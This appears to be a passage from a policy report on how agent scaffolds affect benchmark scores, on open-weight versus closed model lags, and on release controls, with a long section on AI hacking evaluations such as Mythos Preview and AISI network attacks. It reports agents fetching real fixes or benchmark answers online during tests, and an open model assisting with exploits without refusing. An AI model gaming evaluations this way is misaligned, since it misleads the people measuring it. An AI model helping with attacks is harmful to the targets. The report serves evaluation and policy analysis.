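How much a scaffold appears to help depends on the baseline. LATS looked impressive compared with a model that answered after seeing a few examples, but would have looked less so compared with another agent. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compare scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, and they write that many would have looked far better against a baseline that couldn't use tools. The gain that matters for a release control is the gain over an ordinary scaffold *s*₀ that everyone already has, or *f*(*m*, *s*) − *f*(*m*, *s*₀) in the notation used earlier. The difference between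 the best and worst scaffolds in a study can be much larger than that.

The way researchers connect a scaffold to a benchmark can affect scores more than the scaffold's design does. Zheng and colleagues compared five scaffolds on coding tasks with one fixed model and found that scores varied by 27.4 points. But Liu and Han point out that one of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A company's engineers or a determined attacker would presumably fix such a large fault before concluding that the scaffold was poor.

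Whether the scaffold matters as much as the model also depends on which scaffolds and models a study includes. *Doc2Harness* (2026) summarises Zheng and colleagues' results, in which the two mattered about equally. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found something similar among entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Liu and Han describe a broader comparison, Agents' Last Exam, in which the model mattered over three times as much as the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which adjusts for the difficulty of many benchmarks, puts the ratio at about five to one.

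| Comparison | Spread between scaffolds | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' coding tasks | 27.4 points | 29.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified leaderboard | 19.4 points | 22.8 points |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 points | 16.8 points |
| Harbor-Index | 0.087 (raw score) | 0.451 (raw score) |

One badly connected scaffold can widen the range in the first column, and one very weak model can widen the range in the second. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, but this finding has the same limitation. It describes the scaffolds and models on one leaderboard, and it would change if the leaderboard added a few weak models or dropped its weakest scaffold.

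Tuning a scaffold to the benchmark can also inflate its gain. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the leaderboard that Gundlach and colleagues analysed. Most of its scaffolds are specific to one benchmark, such as one whose prompts direct the model through reproducing a paper. A scaffold like this may do well partly because its developers learned the quirks of the test, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to other work. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one scaffold because of data leakage, which means that test material had reached the agent in advance. They also found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online.

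Liu and Han had the same problem on a larger scale. In their early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of attempts the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. A scaffold with a better search tool would have scored higher in the early runs, but that advantage would disappear on a problem nobody had solved yet.

A nearly saturated benchmark, by contrast, hides gains. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% in all three scaffolds, so a perfect scaffold could have added only about 7 points to the lowest score. Saturation can't fully explain the small differences between scaffolds, because one of the Qwen models solved only about 70% of the same tasks and no scaffold raised it much above that. But bug-fixing benchmarks are no longer a good way to measure scaffold gains with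 the strongest models.

Hu and colleagues tested a more open-ended job, writing an entire program from scratch. They started from mini-swe-agent and added five common components: file tools, a planning list, compression of the history, sub-agents, and written guides that the model could load when needed. Together, these raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2. The most reliable improvements came from file tools and from sub-agents with task-specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's. Compressing the history or adding general-purpose sub-agents could make results worse. On bug fixing, by contrast, they found that the OpenHands scaffold's advantage over mini-swe-agent shrank from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. The convergence that the UK AI Security Institute saw on SWE-bench may therefore be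 partly specific to bug fixing.

Limits on tokens, steps and time also affect the comparison. Liu and Han cite a test by Lewis in which a package for managing the history nearly doubled a small model's score. That model had a context window of only 20,000 tokens, so the same package might add little with a larger window. Hu and colleagues ran their models with reasoning turned off and cut the benchmark's usual limit of 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. The effect could be larger or smaller than their 6 to 7 points when the model can reason and work for as long as it needs.

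### Cheaper runs and better runs

Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They note that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a saving of that size equals roughly two years of progress.

This is a reduction in cost, not two years of progress in ability. Suppose one scaffold solves 60% of a set of tasks for $1 each and another solves the same 60% for $100 each. Someone who can already afford the $100 scaffold gets no new ability from the cheaper one, and the model is no closer to a capability threshold. The saving matters to people who couldn't afford the expensive scaffold, and to people who can spend it on longer runs or more attempts.

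More attempts help, but with diminishing returns. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the scaffold of that name, reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. An average run solved 17.9% of the tasks, and 32.7% were solved in at least one of the six runs. The earlier formula for independent attempts, with a 17.9% chance on every task, would predict about 69%. The actual figure was lower because GPT-4 solved some easy tasks repeatedly and failed most tasks in all six runs. A scaffold that cut the cost of a run to a sixth would have let a user on a fixed budget go from solving about 18% of the tasks to at most 33%.

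Hundredfold savings are also far from typical. In Liu and Han's experiment, the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model, and less than 10% more with some others.

### Five scaffolds or five attempts

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReCreate* that human-designed scaffolds leave much of a model's ability unused. Much as in Qian and colleagues' experiment, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote new scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5-mini. It worked from about 20 sample tasks in each of thirteen areas of programming, data analysis, mathematics and everyday digital tasks. On tasks held back for testing, the new scaffolds averaged 66.2%, compared with 60.1% for the best human-designed one. The gains were largest in areas such as mathematics and data analysis. They were under 2 percentage points on bugs in Django and SymPy, two large Python projects,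 and the SymPy gain was a single extra task.

Hao and colleagues' other evidence comes from five open-source scaffolds that had all run GPT-4o on the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 bugs, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five, and only 52 by all of them. Hao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was capable of solving the 37 bugs that the best scaffold missed but another solved, and that the best scaffold prevented it from doing so.

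They do not compare this with what the best scaffold would have achieved in five attempts. Agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, so repetition alone would have solved some extra bugs. In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran three scaffolds ten times each on the same benchmark, which gives an idea of how many extra bugs repetition solves. The table shows their figures for SWE-agent beside Hao and colleagues' result.

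| What ran | Solved by one | Solved by at least one of five | Extra bugs (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, repeated | 20.3% | 31.3% | 33 |
| Aider, repeated | 22.3% | 35.3% | 39 |
| SWE-agent, repeated | 17.9% | 31.3% | 40 |
| Moatless, repeated | 14.0% | 30.3% | 49 |
| Five different scaffolds (Hao and colleagues) | 49.0% (the best) | 61.3% | 37 |

Repeated runs of one scaffold solved 33 to 49 more bugs than a single run, so repetition could account for all 37 of the bugs that Hao and colleagues attribute to better scaffolding. The comparison is rough, because the repeated scaffolds started from much lower scores, which left more bugs for later runs to solve. But the four weaker scaffolds in Hao and colleagues' set solved only 102 to 119 bugs each, while four more runs of the best one would presumably have solved about 147 each.

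Combining different scaffolds may still help. When Zhang and colleagues combined five different agents, the share of bugs that at least one of them solved rose from 26.7% to 48.3%, a bigger gain than from repeating any single agent. But those agents also used different models, so the gain can't all be attributed to the scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues' results on CORE-Bench also leave the effect of combining scaffolds uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, yet its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, and choosing the best scaffold for each task would have given a perfect score. Nadgir and colleagues repeated runs only in Codex, so it is unclear how many of the 12 differences would have appeared between two runs of the same scaffold.

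These combined totals count a bug as solved even if nobody could tell which fix was right. Zhang and colleagues had a language model review each proposed fix and pick the best. With five attempts from one scaffold, the reviewer raised the success rate over a random pick by 3.2 points for both Agentless and Aider, and by 10.1 for Moatless. A free scaffold could produce similar gains without changing the weights, at a little over five times the cost of a single attempt. The reviewer missed many correct fixes because it had to judge them by reading the code. Where a program can check success directly, such as by testing whether an input crashes a piece of software, a scaffold could capture nearly all of the gain from repeated attempts.

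## Can a good scaffold make a weaker model match a stronger one?

A weaker model in a good scaffold can beat a stronger model in a poor one. When both have good scaffolds, the stronger model usually stays ahead, though on some tasks the gap almost disappears. But a release control may fail once the weaker model reaches the capability threshold, even if it still trails the stronger model.

### A simple model of thresholds and lags

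Suppose the best closed model's ability starts at zero and grows by *g* points a month, and the best open-weight model follows the same path *L* months behind, where *L* is the open-weight lag. After *t* months, the closed model's ability is *gt* and the open-weight model's is *g*(*t* − *L*). The closed model reaches a threshold *T* in month *T*/*g*, and the open-weight model reaches it *L* months later.

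If a better scaffold raises both models' scores by *s* points, the closed model reaches the threshold when *gt* + *s* = *T*, which is *s*/*g* months sooner. The open-weight model also gets there *s*/*g* months sooner, so the lag stays the same. If the scaffold gives the open-weight model an extra *d* points, that model reaches the threshold another *d*/*g* months sooner, and the lag shrinks to *L* − *d*/*g*.

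The table works this out for a threshold of 60 points, growth of 2 points a month and a lag of 6 months.

| Scaffold | Closed model crosses | Open-weight model crosses | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scaffold only | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| Adds 10 points to both | Month 25 | Month 31 | 6 months |
| Adds 10 to closed, 14 to open-weight | Month 25 | Month 29 | 4 months |
| Adds 10 to closed, 6 to open-weight | Month 25 | Month 33 | 8 months |
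| Adds 10 to both, but only appears in month 31 | Month 30 | Month 31 | 1 month |

The last row covers models that people have already downloaded. The closed model reaches the 60-point threshold in month 30 with an ordinary scaffold, and its developer restricts it. In month 31 the best open-weight model has 50 points, so it seems to be five months short of the threshold. Then someone publishes the 10-point scaffold, and the open-weight model reaches 60 at once, when nobody can recall its weights. The scaffold helps both models equally, but defenders get one month to prepare instead of six because the closed model reached the threshold before the scaffold existed.

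The date the open-weight model crosses the threshold matters if a control aims to keep an ability out of everyone's reach, while the lag matters if it aims to give defenders a head start. A scaffold that helps everyone equally from the beginning makes the open-weight model cross sooner but doesn't change the length of the head start.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied similar reasoning to the falling cost of training. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can train better models (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and keep their lead as older abilities spread. They can extend that lead by spending more or keeping their discoveries private,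 but can lose it if performance approaches a ceiling, where they can barely improve while others catch up.

Most of this applies to scaffolds too. However, a cheaper training method helps only with models trained afterwards, while a new scaffold can also improve a model that people downloaded a year ago.

The calculation in the table assumes that both kinds of model improve at the same steady rate and that the gain from a scaffold does not change as models improve. None of these assumptions is exactly true. If ability grew by 5 points a month instead of 2, the 10-point scaffold would bring forward the date of reaching the threshold by 2 months instead of 5. The calculation also assumes that a point means the same at every level, which is not true of scores on a nearly saturated test.

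### How many months a scaffold is worth

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) gives one estimate of *s*/*g* from real data. The researchers predicted when agents would solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified. They projected future models' ratings in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and predicted benchmark scores from those ratings. One version of the forecast used 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. The other added results from the best public scaffolds.

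Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best scaffolds, and 22 months later, in January 2028, with the simple one. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the two dates were only 6 months apart. They think this gap is smaller because developers had put far less effort into scaffolds for Cybench.

The 22 months turned out to be much too long, because scores with simple scaffolds rose faster than forecast. The forecast put them at 54% in January 2026, but Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 74.4% in mini-swe-agent at a medium reasoning setting, according to Guo and colleagues. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it did not account for models trained to reason at length. Such training probably gave models some of the capability that elaborate scaffolds had been adding.

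A June 2026 survey by Guo and colleagues also collects SWE-bench Verified scores for several generations of Claude. The table shows each generation's range of scores in scaffolds from outside Anthropic.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% |

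Each model's highest score is within 2 points of the lowest score for the next model in the table. A better scaffold therefore raised scores about as much as switching to the next model did, but not nearly enough to bring Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the level of the Opus models.

The ranges need some corrections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33.6% score comes from a June 2024 run, while its other entries used an updated version from October. Without the June run, its range is only 49.0% to 53.6%. The Opus row combines two models, with the lowest score from Opus 4 and the other two from Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues mention another run in which Opus 4 scored only 67.6%. Pimpale and colleagues found a public scaffold in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2%, well above the survey's maximum. That is still about 5 points below the weakest Opus 4 result, and Opus 4 came out only seven months after the October version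 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one scaffold, a version of SWE-agent with extra tools, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Opus 4, or about 3.5 points a month. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from that scaffold to the scaffold where it scored 62.2% added 13 points, equal to nearly 4 months of progress at that rate. This rough estimate could easily be off by a few months, because it relies on a single benchmark during a period of fast improvement in coding, and the entries differ in settings such as the number of retries.

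Among models of about the same age, the scaffold can determine which scores highest. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex scored between 64.7% and 78.4% depending on the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 between 58.0% and 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4% and 80.2%, so any of the three could rank first or last. The older GPT-5 reached at most 49.6%, below all of these scores.

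### Scaffolding one model and not the other

Scaffolds helped GPT-5.4-mini outperform the larger GPT-5.4 in an experiment by Qian and colleagues, where models wrote scaffolds to help a weaker model answer questions about characters' beliefs. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 61.9%. With scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.3% and reached 91.2% in its best run. Even with scaffolds it wrote itself, it averaged between 66% and 71%.

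For someone who has only GPT-5.4-mini, adding a scaffold may help more than upgrading to GPT-5.4 would. But this result doesn't show that scaffolds close the gap between the two models, because Qian and colleagues never gave GPT-5.4 a scaffold, which anyone with access to it could do. The comparison changes the model and the scaffold at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

Starace similarly considers comparisons between models in different scaffolds close to uninterpretable. For example, the 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions was between scores of 56% and 84%. A model that scored 70% would look much better or much worse than Opus, depending on which Opus score it was compared with.

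The same problem affects published comparisons of commercial models. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 according to its developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% in Claude Code on the official leaderboard, but 85.0% in DeepSeek's own comparison. The DeepSeek model is therefore about 4 points ahead or 2 points behind, depending on which Claude score is used.

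A fairer comparison gives both models a scaffold. Qian and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Five builder models wrote scaffolds for each of the two models, three times.

| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.8% | 76.1% | 27.3 points |
| Average with scaffolds written by models | 75.0% | 87.1% | 12.1 points |
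| Best run with a scaffold written by a model | 91.2% | 93.9% | 2.7 points |
| Scaffold designed by people | 93.9% | 94.1% | 0.2 points |

The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, gained more points and nearly caught up when it used the scaffold designed by people. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash started with much less room to improve. On average, scaffolds cut the two models' error rates by similar shares, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. Whether scaffolds narrowed the gap therefore depends partly on whether one counts points gained or the share of errors removed. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much Gemini gained. If the threshold were 70%, GPT-5.4-mini would be far below it with a plain prompt and above it with an average scaffold.

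The result also depends on which questions are included. On one of the four sets, BigToM, both models did no better than guessing with a plain prompt and rose to around 90% with scaffolds. Averaged over the other three sets, GPT-5.4-mini improved from 48% to 71% while Gemini stayed close to 85%, so the weaker model with a scaffold was still well behind the stronger model with a plain prompt. The scaffolds made Gemini worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set, often where it was already doing well. Users would do better to drop the scaffold in those cases, which would widen the gap again.

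GPT-5.4-mini caught up as far as it did largely because ordinary code and fixed rules in the scaffold produced most of the answers. They produced 86% of the answers in the run that scored 91.2%, and practically all of them in another run, which still scored 87.9%. When code answers the questions, the choice of model hardly matters. The ability came mainly from the builder, which worked out a method and wrote it as code.

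A scaffold can make a weaker model match a stronger one only when someone can turn most of the task into a program. Many of the BigToM questions depend on whether a character saw something happen, which is easy to check with a rule. Even with the best scaffolds, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on questions that didn't involve beliefs about other people's beliefs to 70% on those with the deepest nesting. Finding an unknown flaw in a large program is probably more like those harder questions, although a scaffold can still handle routine parts such as running tests.

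### The Qwen3.6-27B results

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in April 2026, has 27 billion weights, few enough to run on a single workstation. Sukhareva describes it as level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (59.3% against 59.1%) and slightly behind on SWE-bench Verified (77.2% against 79.6%). She reports that an independent researcher raised its SWE-bench score to 90.0% by running it in the Claude Code scaffold. If a scaffold can do that, a small free model running on someone's own hardware could outperform a restricted one.

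The two lower Qwen scores match those in Alibaba Cloud's release announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, but they depend on the test conditions. For SWE-bench, Alibaba used an internal scaffold with a command line and a file editor. For Terminal-Bench, it set a three-hour time limit and provided 32 processors and 48 gigabytes of memory. According to Guo and colleagues, official Terminal-Bench entries must keep each task's default limits, so the tie with Sonnet 4.6 may not be fair. A comparison table on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 6bit* page also shows Qwen tied with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, but 3.7 points behind it on SWE-bench Verified.

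The 90.0% figure comes from a researcher in Jinan, China, who posted it on Qwen's Hugging Face page under the name mrguo6221. The post reports several results for the same unmodified weights, shown here with Alibaba's own results.

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 67.8% |
| Alibaba's internal scaffold | 77.2% |
| Qwen Code, with the researcher's proxy | 87.4% |
| Claude Code, with the researcher's proxy | 90.0% |

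The researcher retried 13 tasks after crashes and corrected the test conditions for four others. Without these retries and corrections, the Claude Code result is 88.0%, so they explain little of the improvement.

The proxy is a much bigger uncertainty. It is a program of about 47,000 lines that translates messages between Claude Code and the model. The researcher has kept its source code private but offered to show it to SWE-bench's official reviewers. Claude Code alone probably isn't responsible for the 22-point gain over mini-swe-agent, because Liu and Han found that two Qwen models did slightly worse in Claude Code. Much of the gain may therefore come from things the proxy does besides translating messages.

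The researcher argues that the similar score with Qwen Code shows the system does not exploit features of the benchmark. That test rules out a trick specific to Claude Code, but not one in the proxy, which was present both times. Web access could also explain the score, since it let models copy the real fixes in Liu and Han's early runs. The researcher has published all the proposed fixes, so others can at least look for copied ones.

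If the result is genuine, a scaffold improved this model after its release. By August 2026, people were reporting a score 13 points above Alibaba's own with the same weights. A regulator who had set an 80% threshold and relied on Alibaba's April figure would have judged the model safe to release. The result would still be weak evidence about free scaffolds, because the essential part of this one is private and took its author three months. It also wouldn't show that Qwen3.6-27B is better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, because nobody has reported running the Claude model through the same proxy.

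Sukhareva also describes a Qwen result that involved a much simpler change. A developer tried to reproduce the model's published score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, but got about 28% with a scaffold that offered only a command line. Adding a file-editing tool raised the score to 50.7%. Many free scaffolds already include such a tool, so this result is better evidence of how a poor scaffold can hide a model's ability than of how far a good one can extend it.

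### Who gains most from better scaffolds

Gundlach and colleagues discuss two opposite effects scaffolds could have on competition between AI companies. First, if good scaffolds are cheap to produce, they could make inexpensive models good enough to compete with the leading ones. Economists would call the scaffold a substitute for a better model. In the model at the start of this section, *d* would be positive and the lag would shrink.

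Scaffolds could also help the strongest models most, in which case *d* would be negative and the lag would grow. Gundlach and colleagues think this is more likely, though they call it speculation. Their reasons include the rising cost of elaborate scaffolds and the advantage of tuning a model and its scaffold to each other.

Studies differ on whether weaker or stronger models gain more from scaffolding. Qian and colleagues' weaker model gained more points, but Starace found that among Claude models on hard GAIA questions, the strongest gained the most from planning scaffolds. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, has one of the best scores on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites. Guo and colleagues report that it scored 74.3% with a scaffold called WebTactix, ahead of the best results they list for Gemini 3 Pro (71.6%) and GPT-5 (71.2%). All three models used specialised scaffolds,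 though each used a different one.

The ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe may explain part of the disagreement. A strong model has little room to improve on tasks it already does well, so a scaffold mainly helps the weaker model there. On harder tasks, a strong model may be better at following a long plan or detecting its own mistakes, so it can gain more from a scaffold that requires these skills. A capability threshold for a new danger is likely to involve harder tasks, at least at first.

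The evidence on whether companies benefit from training a model and scaffold together is also mixed. Sukhareva cites Terminal-Bench 2.1 results in which GPT-5.5 scored 5.1 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus 2, a scaffold from outside the company, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.8 points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code. But on the earlier version of the test, Guo and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.6 its lowest score, 18 points below the best scaffold. Google's Gemini CLI also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its lowest score, 21 points below the best.

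Open-weight models may also have such an advantage. Moonshot, whose models are open-weight, reported 88.3% for Kimi K3 in its own Kimi Code scaffold, while the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured 85.0% in another. This 3.3-point difference is about as large as those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If open-weight developers can tune their models and scaffolds as well as the leaders do, *d* will be close to zero and the lag will stay roughly the same.

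The outcome of this dispute matters much more for the lag than for a fixed threshold. In the example where the scaffold adds 10 points to the closed model's score and only 6 to the open-weight model's, the lag grows from 6 to 8 months, but the open-weight model still crosses the threshold 3 months sooner than it would have with the ordinary scaffold. A scaffold can also make a weak model worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Starace's Claude models, scored only 22.6% on the easier GAIA questions in the scaffold that plans everything in advance. Its users could go back to a plain loop, though, so a new scaffold can bring the crossing date forward but can't delay it.

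## What has happened with hacking ability, the main test so far?

In mid-2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models at hacking by roughly four to seven months, and probably by more at the hardest parts of an attack. Scaffolds have helped open-weight models find flaws in real software, but the tests so far do not show that a scaffold can make them match the models developers restrict. Hacking is still the best test available, because Anthropic withheld a model over its hacking ability and government institutes then measured how quickly open-weight models caught up.

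### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw. The model had also written exploits, programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Fort accepts in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that such results are real, although his company, AISLE, has a rival system for finding and fixing flaws.

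Anthropic gave vetted access to the model to members of Project Glasswing, a group that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as a few major technology companies. Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks have all reported on their use of it. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. By June a growing number of financial firms also had access, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

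The delay was supposed to let these companies find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic did not expect to keep the ability scarce for long, and its announcement warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. So the restriction was an attempt to give defenders a head start, and its success depends on how long the head start lasted and what defenders did with it. (An export order in June 2026, which according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* made Anthropic pull its Mythos and Fable models, was a separate decision by the US government.)

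### How large a jump it was

Some people in the security business thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separately considers two abilities an attacker needs: vulnerability discovery, or finding a weakness in a program, and exploit development, or turning a known weakness into a working attack.

The evidence is strong for exploit development. The researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the results for models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

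The two models scored about the same in the comparisons that sceptics cited, but some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. On Cooling Tower, a simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for testing, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members received completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

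Progress in finding vulnerabilities is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also funded a lot of searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

The partners' own reports are mixed. Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including Mythos Preview, did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI scanners had already checked that code.

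Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding security flaws, and that Mythos Preview improves on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter. If so, Anthropic's restriction limited the ability to exploit flaws much more than the ability to find them.

The size of the jump also affects how long a head start could last. If open-weight models follow the trend with a lag of 4 to 7 months, they would take 11 to 14 months from April 2026, or until March to June 2027, to match a model 7 months ahead of the trend. If open-weight developers make a similar jump themselves, they would catch up in only 4 to 7 months, between August and November 2026.

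### AISI's measurements of the lag

The figure of 4 to 7 months comes from a July 2026 study, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It considered these the open-weight models most likely to be the best at hacking.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, cryptography and attacking websites. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

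The other part tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. The model starts with a foothold in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI averaged the results of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even at release.

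| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap appears to have narrowed. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer long attacks, although its other simulated networks gave broadly similar results. All these figures measure how quickly open-weight models matched the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. AISI warns that they do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos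 Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in hacking ability. It rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On these tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models in hacking than in overall ability.

A better scaffold might improve GLM-5.2's results. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and that its results probably underestimate them slightly. Someone who spent months tuning a scaffold for GLM-5.2 could therefore bring it to a capability threshold sooner than one would expect from the tests, even if the lag stayed the same.

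How much a scaffold could add depends partly on why GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. Better memory and planning tools might help the model sustain a plan, but they would do much less to make up for a missing skill.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. (AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.)

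For the price of one Opus run on the network, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts might make up for a low success rate, but not if every run gets stuck at the same step.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and CAISI then jointly evaluated a stronger open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they used the same 32-step attack and ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench scores a model on how far it gets towards full control of the program.

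| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps on the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The gap was widest in exploit development, where Mythos Preview had made its clearest advance. On the simulated network, however, Kimi K3 finished the entire attack in one of its ten runs, while the strongest closed model did so in six or seven.

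Whether Kimi K3 had crossed a threshold depends on how a regulator defines one. It could complete the attack, but was well short of doing so reliably. If its true success rate were 10%, seven independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of producing at least one success. But a single success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Repeated attempts would also be riskier against a real company, because its security team might notice the first failure and block the way in. No one monitors the simulated network. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. AISI had similarly found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. AISI plans to test models against networks with active defenders.

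The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, helped with exploit development and attacks without refusing. For someone without vetted access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores, and Kimi K3 may be more useful for some malicious tasks.

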